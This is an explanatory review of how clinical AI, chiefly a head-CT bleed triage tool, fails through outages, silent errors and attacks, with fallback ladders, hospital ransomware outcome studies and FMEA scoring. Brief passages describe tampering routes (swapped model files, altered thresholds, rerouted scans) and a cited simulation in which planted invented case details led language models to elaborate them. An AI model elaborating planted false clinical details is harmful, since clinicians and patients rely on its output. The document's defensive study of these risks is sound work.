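# Keeping clinical AI safe when infrastructure fails or inputs are hostile: graceful degradation and fallback design

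## What clinical AI depends on and what it means to fail safely

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help clinicians diagnose, monitor or treat patients. Radiology is its largest field. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) counts 692 AI algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2023, 531 of them for radiology. All of these programs rely on a hospital to supply data, a network, computing power and a clinician who looks at the result. Any of these can fail, and criminals sometimes attack them.

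Availability is the share of time during which a system can do its job. Graceful degradation means losing function in planned steps that each remain safe, instead of stopping abruptly or carrying on with wrong output. A fallback is whatever takes over when staff cannot use or trust the main system. It can be a simpler model, a fixed rule, a device setting, or a person with a paper form. In a silent failure, the system keeps producing plausible but wrong output, and nothing signals the error.

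### One head CT, from scanner to worklist

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department after a fall and a doctor orders a head CT, an X-ray scan in slices. The hospital runs a triage tool, an AI program that looks for bleeding inside the skull and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis but can get to urgent scans much sooner. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites one deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. The gain was smaller in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, where the AI result came about 59 minutes before the radiologist's. The loss to a hospital when the tool stops depends heavily on how long its scans wait without it.

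Chatterjee and colleagues documented a very similar chain in a US health system's program to screen abdominal CTs for fatty liver. Their logs show where scans drop out.

An imaging model depends first on the scanner. If a technologist chooses the wrong settings or the patient moves, the model receives images unlike the ones it was trained on. An attacker with access to the scanner could alter the images or the tags that identify the patient and the body part. The files then have to cross the hospital network. A failed switch or a badly configured firewall stops them, and an intruder could delay them or, if the traffic is unencrypted, change them on the way.

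Clinical AI also depends on the image archive and the routing software. In the system that Chatterjee and colleagues built, the technologist marks a scan as complete, the patient record sends a message to the archive, and software there checks the billing code and image tags and forwards matching scans to the AI server. Scans can go missing at each handover. Over 60 days the hospitals produced 3,178 potentially eligible studies, of which 2,697 reached the server. The server rejected 1,706 of those because the slices were too thick, too thin or uneven. The rejections were deliberate, since nobody had tested the algorithm on such images, but a radiologist who did not know the rule would see no result. Upgrades are another hazard. *A case report of system configuration issue in medical imaging* describes an upgrade that left an imaging system wrongly configured, and it recommends thorough testing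 before any change and a backup system that is ready immediately. An attacker who gained access to the routing rules could exclude a scanner's images from analysis without altering them.

The model server often sits in a commercial cloud, as it did here. It can run short of capacity. Early on, scans arrived faster than the server could process them, so the team dropped chest CTs to cut the load. An attacker could swap the model file or raise the threshold above which the tool flags a bleed. The login service, which checks the identity of people and programs, is easy to forget because it does no clinical work. If it fails, working machines reject each other's connections and the radiologist may be unable to open the worklist. Stolen credentials would give an intruder access to most of the other steps.

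Finally, the results must return to the archive and the patient's record. The analysis finished on all 991 studies that the server accepted, but only 784 sets of results arrived. The other 207, about a fifth, were lost to network errors that occurred in batches. The team later traced these errors to connections that failed when the server had run for more than a week without a restart, and scheduled automatic resets. An attacker who interfered at this stage could file a result under the wrong patient or remove the flags from the worklist.

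The radiologist sees a worklist with some scans flagged. An unflagged scan may be one in which the model found no bleed or one that the model never received, and the two look identical unless the worklist marks the second kind as "not analysed". Even when the tool is working, an unflagged scan can still contain a bleed. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* followed three head-CT products in routine use for more than 15 months and found that they missed 15 of 580, 11 of 238 and 19 of 283 bleeds.

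### Accidental or deliberate, visible or silent

Two questions sort these failures usefully: did somebody intend the cause, and does anybody notice the effect? Both distinctions are old ones in computer engineering. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate malicious faults from non-malicious ones, and signalled failures, in which the system detects the loss and warns its users, from unsignalled ones. (Confusingly, they use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. Writers on clinical AI mostly mean the reverse, as when *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* warns of "confident but incorrect outputs".)

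The familiar kind of failure is accidental and visible. In 2026, computers went down around noon at more than 12 hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group in Massachusetts, according to WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026). Staff switched to paper forms, and care continued except for some elective outpatient procedures. The group had ruled out a cyberattack but had not yet found the cause when WHDH reported the outage.

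Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, is deliberate and usually very visible. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, describes a 2020 attack on a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network. The organisation disconnected that hospital from all the others to stop the spread, and the radiologists lost their normal workflow partly because of this disconnection. Any fallback plan for an attack has to allow for the possibility that the safest response is to switch off systems that still work.

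*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (Lipskiy and Flowerday, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, revisits two cases of accidental, silent failure that other researchers had already published. A pneumonia detector for chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from and how common pneumonia was there, so its accuracy varied between hospitals. A commercial sepsis predictor, in use at many hospitals, missed many cases while producing a heavy load of alerts. Neither program crashed. The researchers who had trained the pneumonia detector found its weakness by comparing its results across hospitals, and a team independent of the developer found the sepsis predictor's weakness by testing it. Lipskiy and Flowerday argue, plausibly, that a single hospital may see only part of such a pattern.

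Failures that are both deliberate and silent are the hardest to illustrate from a real ward. *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which researchers planted invented details in clinical cases. The language models elaborated on those details, and simple warnings in the prompt did not solve the problem. A successful attack of this type would leave little to report, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

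A failure can also change category, from an outage that everyone notices to incomplete data on a working screen, which is much easier to miss. In January 2026 a hardware fault took down dosage, results and patient-note systems in New Zealand's southern hospitals for most of a day. Health NZ told staff at 8.16 that evening that it had resolved the problem. The next day, an unnamed senior employee told RNZ that at least one application was still not pulling data through correctly (*Public Service Association says southern hospitals experienced major IT outage*, 2026).

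### When stopping is safe

Engineers distinguish fail-safe systems from fail-operational ones. As the term is commonly used, a fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a harmless state, which usually means stopping. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after the fault, perhaps in a cruder form.

Avižienis and colleagues define fail-safe more carefully, in a way that is more useful in medicine. They call a failure minor when its harm is about as large as the benefit the working system would have given, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger. A system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Stopping is not part of the definition, so whether a stop counts as safe depends on what happens to the patient afterwards.

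If a tool that drafts notes from recorded consultations stops working, the doctor types the note instead. The hospital loses roughly the time the tool would have saved, so the failure is minor and the tool may stop. It should certainly stop before it writes an invented drug dose into the record. A ventilator keeps a patient breathing who cannot breathe alone, and its controller only adjusts the breaths more finely. But if the ventilator stops when the controller does, the patient may die within minutes. The controller therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that when it fails, the ventilator keeps delivering breaths at a fixed setting and sounds an alarm until somebody arrives.

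*Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* (Khashu, 2026) recommends that a system default to safe modes that "preserve human control" when its performance drops. The paper is conceptual and does not test this advice. The advice is probably enough for the documentation tool, but it is incomplete for the ventilator, because human control helps only if a competent person is already at the bedside.

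The CT triage tool falls somewhere between these two, and its position can change. Chatterjee and colleagues could tolerate lost results because their radiologists did not need the liver measurement to look after the patient. A head-CT tool is in the same position on the day a hospital installs it, since the radiologists were reading every scan without it the week before. A few years later that may no longer be true. Participants in the interview study *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about this. Hospitals redesign whole care pathways around an AI function, such as giving a scan result while the patient is still in the room instead of weeks later, and if the AI then becomes unavailable, problems spread quickly along the pathway in what the study calls "failure cascades". If a hospital reduces its night-time radiology cover because the tool reliably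 moves bleeds to the top of the queue, stopping the tool has become dangerous even though the software is the same.

### A ladder for the CT tool

Graceful degradation needs its steps written down in advance. For the head-CT tool they could look like this:

| Step | What happens to the scan | What triggers it | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full function | The model analyses every eligible scan and reorders the worklist | Results arrive on time and routine checks pass | Radiologists, through a status light and the time of the last result |
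| Reduced function | The model analyses only some scans; the worklist marks the rest "not analysed" | A growing queue, late results, or images outside the tested range | Radiologist on duty, imaging IT |
| Simpler rule | The worklist sorts by a fixed rule, such as the urgency the referring doctor entered | The model server does not respond after a set number of tries, or its output looks abnormal | Radiologists, emergency doctors, IT on call, the supplier |
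| No AI, staff told | Radiologists read in order of arrival; doctors telephone about urgent patients | The data behind the rule are missing or wrong, or somebody suspects tampering | Everyone who acts on head CTs, including the stroke and neurosurgery teams |
| Full manual working | Radiologists read at the scanner and report by phone and on paper | The network or archive is down, or the hospital has disconnected it | The whole hospital and its incident managers |

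The bottom step has the clearest real precedent. After the Cleveland attack, radiologists viewed images on the scanner's own console, wrote their reports on paper, stored images on CDs and DVDs and communicated by phone and fax.

Emergency doctors appear early in the table because they may have come to expect a quick call about a bad scan. If nobody tells them the tool is off, they can mistake the lack of a call for a sign that the scan is fine.

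Setting the triggers is harder than naming the steps. A time limit is easy to enforce. Chatterjee and colleagues required results within ten minutes and averaged 2.8 minutes, though they concede that even this may be too slow for trauma or stroke. But a time limit can't catch a silent failure, because the answers still arrive on time. Someone has to check the answers, for instance by sending through a test scan with a known bleed or by comparing the week's flags with the radiologists' final reports. Avižienis and colleagues note that such checks can also be wrong, either raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. If false alarms send a hospital to the simpler rule every few days, staff will soon ignore the notice.

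The appropriate fallback is different when the cause is deliberate. Reduced function is sensible when the server is merely overloaded. But if somebody may have altered the model, running it on fewer scans does not protect patients, so the hospital should go straight to working without it.

Each step also has to survive whatever disabled the one above it. A sorting rule that runs on the same cloud server as the model will fail when that server does. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the main system and its backup. An inexpensive remedy here is to keep the rule inside the worklist software. Yang and colleagues propose similar logic for AI agents in cancer diagnosis, though nobody has yet tested it in a clinic. After a time-out, the software stops calling the failing service. It then retries within a limit, switches to a validated alternative, returns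 a partial result labelled as partial, or abstains and passes the case to a person. The log records the failed attempt and the path taken.

The New Zealand outage suggests that returning to full function should have its own rule. A known scan reaching the worklist is a better trigger for the return than an email saying the problem is solved. In Cleveland, returning to full function also required staff to send the stored images to the archive by hand and dictate the reports again so that they appeared in the patients' records.

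### Why direct evidence is scarce

AI outages are not especially rare, but researchers who encounter them have sound statistical reasons for excluding them from the analysis or combining them with something else, and they do so.

Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, switched a fracture detector on and off on alternate days in a children's emergency department in Leipzig. The program ran on a server inside the hospital rather than in the cloud, but it was still unavailable on about 16 study days over six months because of failed hard drives, accidental server shutdowns and firewall trouble. The protocol counted patients from those days in the group without AI. Doctors' readings needed correction the next day in 8.6% of cases without AI and 5.7% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The study cannot show whether an unexpected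 loss of the tool is worse than a planned day without it, because it pooled the two. These doctors were also unusually well prepared for losing the tool, since they worked without it every other day.

*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an overloaded graphics processor halted all AI analysis for 14 of the 93 days of a 2023 study in Taiwan. The researchers excluded the 3,610 affected examinations when they measured speed, so their median of 10.6 seconds per image covers only the days when the system worked. They had also hidden the AI output from the treating doctors, so the outage could not have affected any patient. They note that published studies seldom report such practical matters.

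Some better records of failures are on the way. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a randomised trial of fracture detection, requires that patients follow the standard care pathway whenever the software or network fails and that every failure be logged centrally. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its network to such reports only in August 2026. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a trial that cut off a working AI without warning to see what happened to patients.

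Most current evidence about losing clinical AI is indirect. Hospital outages show what happens to patients when computer systems go down, but AI was seldom the part that mattered. Engineering analyses and software designs address AI more directly but often don't extend to clinical use, while some medical devices, such as automated insulin pumps, have run with built-in fallbacks for years. Some experiments attack models or let them abstain on difficult cases. A smaller group of studies examines clinicians working without the AI they were used to.

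## What happened to patients when hospital systems failed

Ransomware gangs and faulty software updates shut down hospital computers fairly often. If the timing of a shutdown is unrelated to who is in hospital, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare people who were inpatients at the time with similar people elsewhere.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The abstract, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. It also reports that deaths in hospital rose by 34–38% among patients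 already admitted when the attack began.

The absolute numbers are less alarming but still serious. About 3.7% of the patients in the study died in hospital. In their appendix, Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised the risk of dying in hospital by 1.27 percentage points in their main comparison and 1.40 points in an alternative one, or roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients already in hospital when the attack started. The standard error on the main estimate implies a range of about 0.4 to 2.1 points for the true increase.

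McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describe the method at length in an earlier draft of the paper. They found 74 attacks involving hospitals between 2016 and 2021. A hospital under attack sends ambulances elsewhere and postpones some care, which changes the mix of patients it admits. In the draft, the share of inpatients with a heart attack, stroke or sepsis fell by 1.7 percentage points in the first week. Simply comparing death rates among patients admitted before and during an attack therefore can't show whether care got worse or the patients were different.

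Patients who were already in hospital avoid this problem, because they were admitted before anybody knew about the attack. However, patients still in hospital on any given date are sicker, on average, than those who have already gone home, since sicker patients tend to stay longer. The researchers therefore measured the usual size of this gap at hospitals that had not been attacked. Their main comparison group was matched hospitals in the same state but in a different referral region, to exclude nearby hospitals that might be taking diverted patients. The alternative group was hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

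Before any adjustment for age or illness, mortality at the matched hospitals was 2.77 percentage points higher among patients still in the hospital on the attack date than among patients discharged in the weeks before. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 3.95 points. The difference between the gaps, 1.18 points, is the estimated effect of the attack. Adjusting for age, chronic conditions and type of admission changes the estimate only to 1.27 points. This is reassuring because the adjustment should have shrunk the estimate if the attacked hospitals had simply had sicker patients that week.

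The estimate depends somewhat on the details of the analysis, which is a reason for caution. The draft, which compared attacked hospitals with other general hospitals in the same state, found a rise of only 0.77 points, which chance could just about explain. In the published version, leaving out the two largest attacks gives an estimate of 1.15 points, but the margin of error reaches zero.

The other reason is that, in the draft, deaths within 30 days of discharge did not rise in the same way. The 30-day figure may just be noisier, or some attacks may have kept dying patients in hospital who would otherwise have gone home or to a hospice, changing where patients died more than how many died. The rise in hospital deaths is probably real, and in the draft it was larger in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care (1.28 to 1.87 points). It is less certain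 how many lives the attacks shortened by more than a few weeks.

The toll of hospital cyberattacks across the United States has been modest so far. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), cites the Neprash team's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the study period, or about one a month. The estimate excludes patients with other insurance.

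The claims data don't show which missing system harmed patients. One clue is that imaging fell furthest in the draft's breakdown of outpatient revenue, by 44% in the first week, so hospitals evidently struggled to take or read scans. But staff treating the same patients also lost access to drug charts, blood results and often telephones, and the study design can't separate the effects of these losses.

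### The CrowdStrike outage, seen from outside

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The machines that installed it crashed and kept restarting, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning US hospital networks from the internet to detect ransomware, so *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) could compare the day of the outage with two weeks of normal readings.

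They used two kinds of scan. One probed each hospital's internet addresses about every three hours and counted how many responded. A count two standard deviations below the hospital's normal level marked the start of a disruption. The other sent requests to the standard connection that outside programs use to fetch patient records. One or both scans detected a disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). The record connections had 128 failures that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks.

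The team then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 affected services was for by visiting its web address or reading the code of its login page. They judged 239 to be patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, access to scans and staff portals for patient records. Another 169, such as staff rotas, helped run the hospital. More than half were irrelevant to care, or the team could not identify them. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, though about 8% took more than two days.

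A scan can show that a records server is unreachable from the internet, but staff inside the hospital might still be using it. Tully and colleagues had no clinicians at the affected hospitals to confirm what had happened. They also had no patient data, so they could not assess harm. Their sample covered only organisations that use Epic, a large supplier of electronic records.

The method can also miss failures of clinical AI, much of which runs in a commercial cloud or behind a firewall. The team acknowledges that such services are hard to measure from outside. A head-CT triage tool could have been down at hundreds of hospitals that day without appearing in these figures. On the other hand, some of the 759 hospitals may have lost little more than a donation page.

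### The hospitals next door

On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a group of four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The hospitals lost electronic records, imaging systems and telemedicine, and the disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two nearby emergency departments whose computers worked normally throughout. It compared 19,857 visits from the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after the systems came back.

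| Measure at the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Median total stay of patients admitted to a ward | 614 min | 822 min | 680 min |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
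| Median time from arrival to CT scan, suspected stroke | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

In the last two rows, confirmed strokes more than doubled, yet patients with a suspected stroke reached the scanner as fast as before. The departments seem to have protected their most urgent pathway and let other patients wait longer, especially those in the waiting room. More than twice as many people there gave up and left. This is a kind of graceful degradation, although we can't tell from the study how the people who left fared afterwards.

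The study had no comparison region, so the attack may not account for all of the rise. Visits stayed well above their April level even after the attacked hospitals had recovered, which suggests that visits were already rising for some other reason. The ambulance figures are better evidence of spillover because they jumped by 35% and then fell most of the way back.

*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) covers cardiac arrests at the same two neighbouring hospitals over the same 12 weeks. There were 21 before the attack, 38 during it and 19 after. Among patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% (4 of 10) before the attack to 4.5% (1 of 22) during it, then returned to about 41% (5 of 12). People often quote these percentages, and the review by Straw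 and colleagues repeats them without the patient counts.

The fall in survival from 4 in 10 to 1 in 22 is unlikely to be chance, and longer ambulance journeys are a plausible cause. But Pham and colleagues lacked complete data on journey times, and on whether a bystander had seen the collapse or started resuscitation, either of which can decide whether a patient lives. The patients may also have differed. Before the cyberattack, 33% of all the arrests began with a heart rhythm that responds to an electric shock, compared with 21% during it and 47% after. Patients with such a rhythm have a much better outlook. These differences could be due to chance, but the proportion moved in the same direction as survival and could explain part of the drop.

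Cardiac arrests inside the two hospitals followed a similar course, with good outcomes in 4 of 11, then 1 of 16, then 4 of 7. Crowding is a more natural explanation for these than ambulance delays, since the number of admitted patients waiting in the emergency department for a bed rose from about 15 a day to 25.

This is compatible with Neprash and colleagues' finding of no increase in deaths at hospitals near an attacked one. Their estimate for hospitals in the same referral region was 0.13 points, with a margin of error small enough to exclude a rise on the scale seen at the attacked hospitals. A few dozen cardiac arrests in one badly hit county would hardly change an average over nearly two million admissions and dozens of attacks, many of them mild. Most patients at a neighbouring hospital are probably safe, and the danger falls on the few who could be harmed by a delay of minutes.

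Spillover also depends on whether there are other hospitals nearby. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* reports similar first-week falls in admissions at rural hospitals (14.7%) and urban ones (16.9%). The consequences probably differed, because Straw and colleagues cite a finding that the distance and travel time to the nearest working hospital were four to seven times greater for the rural hospitals.

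### Two readings of WannaCry

The WannaCry ransomware spread across the world on 12 May 2017. In England, 34 hospital trusts, which run National Health Service hospitals, lost access to their systems, and the attack disrupted 46 more. A researcher found a way to stop it spreading that evening, but the disruption lasted about a week. Two teams later studied deaths and appeared to reach opposite conclusions.

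*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients per day than expected during the attack week and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. It found no change in deaths, but it counted only deaths in emergency departments, which are rare, at about 0.3 per trust per day. The estimated difference between infected and other trusts was zero, with a margin of 0.1 either way, so the study could have missed a rise of up to about a third. That is close to the size of the effect that Neprash and colleagues later found in the United States. The study also left out deaths on the wards, where the patients in the American study had died. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

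Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, studied whether hospitals do better when they can see family doctors' records. They included WannaCry as one of many background variables and found that affected trusts scored 7.3 points higher on a standardised mortality index for 2017 (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). They suggest that their result differs from Ghafur's because the earlier study looked only at the first week and at emergency departments.

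That is a fair point about the earlier study, but the later figure is still implausible as an effect of the attack. Such indices usually take 100 as the expected level, in which case 7.3 points means about 7% more deaths than expected over a whole year, or nearly four weeks' worth. For WannaCry to have caused them, a disruption lasting about a week would have had to kill nearly four times as many people as normally die in hospital in a week.

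A more likely explanation is that the affected trusts already differed from the others before the attack. None of them had installed the Microsoft update that would have protected them, and a trust that neglects its computers may well be short of money or poorly managed in ways that also affect patients. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for staffing, bed occupancy, deprivation and a measure of digital maturity, but they compared trusts with one another in a single year, not each trust with its own record before the attack. They say only that the association "bears further investigation". Neither study is strong evidence about whether WannaCry killed anyone. Answering that would require weekly ward deaths at infected and uninfected trusts, before and after 12 May.

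### Which patients are most at risk

Averages are of limited use to a hospital deciding what to protect first. Straw and colleagues found 59 published studies, from 13 countries, of cyberattacks that had affected care. These studies described 132 distinct harms to patients. The team added 184 more from Reddit posts that its clinicians had checked for relevance.

They describe two groups at particular risk. The first is patients for whom minutes or hours are decisive, such as those with a stroke, a cardiac arrest or major injuries. The second, less obvious group is people who depend on digital systems to stay well and can deteriorate quickly without them. For example, a patient with diabetes may lose glucose sensor readings at home, become seriously ill as a result, and then arrive at a hospital that cannot process blood tests.

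Cancer patients are also in this second group. At one centre, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy fell by 63% at first. Elsewhere, clinicians lost access to cloud-based prescribing software and had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Patients partway through radiotherapy were also at risk because staff could no longer look up how much radiation each patient had already received. A gap in treatment also gives a tumour time to regrow.

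Intensive care is perhaps the closest case to clinical AI. A review by Straw and colleagues cites Choudhuri and co-authors, who note that intensive care units often rely on computers to calculate doses, work out how to adjust drugs, and interpret trends. When those computers stop, staff have to do calculations that they normally only check. The review also reports that Neprash and colleagues found larger effects on mortality in intensive care patients, although these patients are also the sickest and would suffer most from almost any disruption.

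Some of the harms came from failures in systems that few people would call clinical. Staff described door locks and pagers failing while a patient needed urgent help, and a hospital in France cancelled operations because it could not verify that its instruments were sterile. One Reddit post alleged that a baby died after a monitor tracked the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's. If the account is true, the monitor's error went unnoticed during an outage that staff already knew about.

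These reports can't be used to calculate how often problems occur, because the counts depend on who writes papers and who posts online. Migraine and chronic pain, for example, feature heavily on Reddit because people there described not getting their prescriptions. The Reddit accounts are also anonymous, so the team could check that they were relevant but could do little to verify them. Formal reporting has gaps too, and several staff wrote that their employers had discouraged them from reporting problems. The review is best used as a list of things that can go wrong, which people need when writing a fallback plan.

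### How far this carries over to AI

The 34–38% rise in deaths should not be applied to an AI outage, because ransomware can deprive a hospital of its records, laboratory results, scans and telephones at the same time. If only the head-CT triage tool stops, a radiologist still reads the scan, and the harm is limited to the effects of the delay on the few patients with a bleed. The ransomware figures are probably well above any realistic estimate of the harm from losing AI that advises a clinician who could manage without it.

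An AI outage would look more like a general outage if the software had become the only practical way to do a task. This can happen without anyone deciding it, as when intensive care staff stop calculating doses by hand. The hospital that has cut its night-time radiology cover is in the same position. Most of the patients in these studies were in hospital between 2016 and 2021, when clinicians had generally learned to work without AI and could go back to doing so. Later clinicians who have not had that practice may cope less well with an outage.

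The number of hospitals affected also matters. San Diego's patients could go elsewhere because the neighbouring hospitals were working. If many hospitals in a region rely on one supplier's AI, a failure at that supplier could affect all of them at once, as CrowdStrike's failure did, and diverting patients to nearby hospitals would do little to help.

An AI failure could be worse than its small size suggests. When ransomware strikes, hospitals divert ambulances and postpone operations, and in the American data they treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week. Hospitals don't divert ambulances when a triage tool is down, so staff would have less help and just as many patients.

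The other difference is that everyone knows when ransomware has struck. Staff switch to paper procedures within hours, and researchers can measure outcomes from a known date. When a system fails silently, staff don't know to switch and researchers don't know when to start measuring, so these natural experiments provide little evidence about what may well be the more dangerous kind of failure for AI.

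The design of the Neprash study would transfer well to AI outages. When a cloud supplier's service fails, its logs record the exact time, and the failure is unrelated to which patients are in the hospital. Hospitals that don't use the product would serve as controls. The difficulty would be getting enough admissions. Neprash and colleagues needed about 278,000 to detect a rise of 1.27 points, and not by a wide margin. If losing an AI tool had a tenth of that effect, a study would need roughly a hundred times as many admissions, or nearly 28 million, to detect it equally clearly.

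For most AI tools, studies of outages should therefore measure delays in care rather than deaths. Dameff and colleagues got useful results from two emergency departments in 12 weeks by measuring how long patients waited for a scan. For a head-CT tool, the equivalent would be to compare the time from scan to report, for patients found to have a bleed, between days when the tool was down and days when it was working. Hospitals already hold most of this information but often lack a reliable record of when the AI was off.

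## Analysing hazards and calculating availability

A hospital has to plan for the failure of an AI tool before it has seen many failures. Engineers have several methods for doing this, based on a description of the system instead of a record of accidents. The US Department of Defense used early versions in the 1960s. Radiotherapy departments began adopting these methods in 2007, and *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 published analyses of X-ray treatment. Radiotherapy is a helpful model for clinical AI because its staff give dangerous treatments every day with machines too complicated for anyone to check completely.

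### Scoring each way a part can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a bottom-up method. A team from several professions maps the process as a series of steps and lists every way each step could fail, with the causes and effects. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how often it occurs, how severe its effects would be and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first, then scores the process again to see whether the changes have helped.

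*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies this to a simple imaging workflow. A patient has a PET/CT scan, an AI model marks possible tumours, and doctors use the result to choose a treatment. An occurrence score of 1 means that a failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and 10 means more than 5%. A severity score of 10 means a catastrophe. A detection score of 1 means that staff would notice at least 99% of the failures, and 10 means 20% or fewer. All the scores are estimates.

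| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Input outside the model's valid range | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Doctors misread the data through human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Doctors misread the data because the AI output is wrong | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Non-robust model (small changes in the image can make its answer wrong) | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

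Most of the difference in score between the non-robust model and the network comes from detection. Occurrence and severity alone give the model 24 and the network 16, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying by their detection scores of 10 and 1 raises the ratio to 15. The detection scores differ because staff notice a network failure at once, whereas nothing on the screen shows that the model has left a tumour unmarked.

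The low score for network failure depends on an assumption about the software that can be wrong. The network errors that lost about a fifth of the results in Chatterjee and colleagues' liver-screening programme would score 10 for occurrence. If the worklist also failed to mark the missing results, the detection score might be 8, and the overall score for network failure would rise from 16 to 10 × 4 × 8 = 320, making it the worst problem in the table.

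Suppose the hospital adds an input check to protect against the non-robust model. The check compares each scan's slice thickness, scanner settings and general appearance with the range in which the hospital has tested the model, and rejects anything outside it. If the team judges that this lowers the detection score from 10 to 5, the number falls to 3 × 8 × 5 = 120.

A 5 may be generous, because the check catches unusual scans but a non-robust model can also fail on one that looks ordinary. A team could test its guess by counting how many of the model's known errors the check would have stopped. Similarly, Mercolli and colleagues recommend that the hospital regularly run its own test set through the model, including corrupted images and adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output.

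### Whether the product means anything

The three scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, and multiplying the scores assumes that it is. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes some odd consequences. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as a product. A failure with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 8 scores 192, as does one with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the score of the less severe failure and only 24 to that of the more severe one.

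Tied scores are also a practical problem. In the table, human error and misleading AI output both score 120, as does the non-robust model once the hospital has added the input check. The three need quite different remedies, and a hospital cannot use the score to choose between them. Mercolli and colleagues themselves question whether multiplying the scores is meaningful.

Many radiotherapy teams think the number only has to put failures in a rough order for discussion, according to Hindmarsh and colleagues, who warn against comparing numbers between hospitals. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but not of the fixed cut-offs, most often 100 or 125, that many of the same teams use to decide which failures need action.

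A stronger reply is to stop multiplying. The car industry now uses a look-up table called Action Priority, which assigns each of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores to high, medium or low priority. It gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Since the table involves no arithmetic, the objection about ranks doesn't apply to it. Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, wanted a version that a hospital could adapt without reviewing 1,000 cells, so they approximated the table with a weighted sum:

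1.34 × severity + 1.20 × occurrence + 0.46 × detection

A total of 15.5 or more is medium priority, 19.2 or more is high, and 24 or more is very high. Adding ranks is open to the same objection as multiplying them, although it distorts less. Applied to the imaging example as an illustration, the sum puts misleading AI output at 21.5 (high) and the non-robust model at 18.9 (medium), which reverses their order. The input check lowers the non-robust model's total to 16.6, which is still medium, although the check had halved the risk priority number. Under the stricter limits that Kornek and Bert chose for their own department, the same check would move the model from high to medium.

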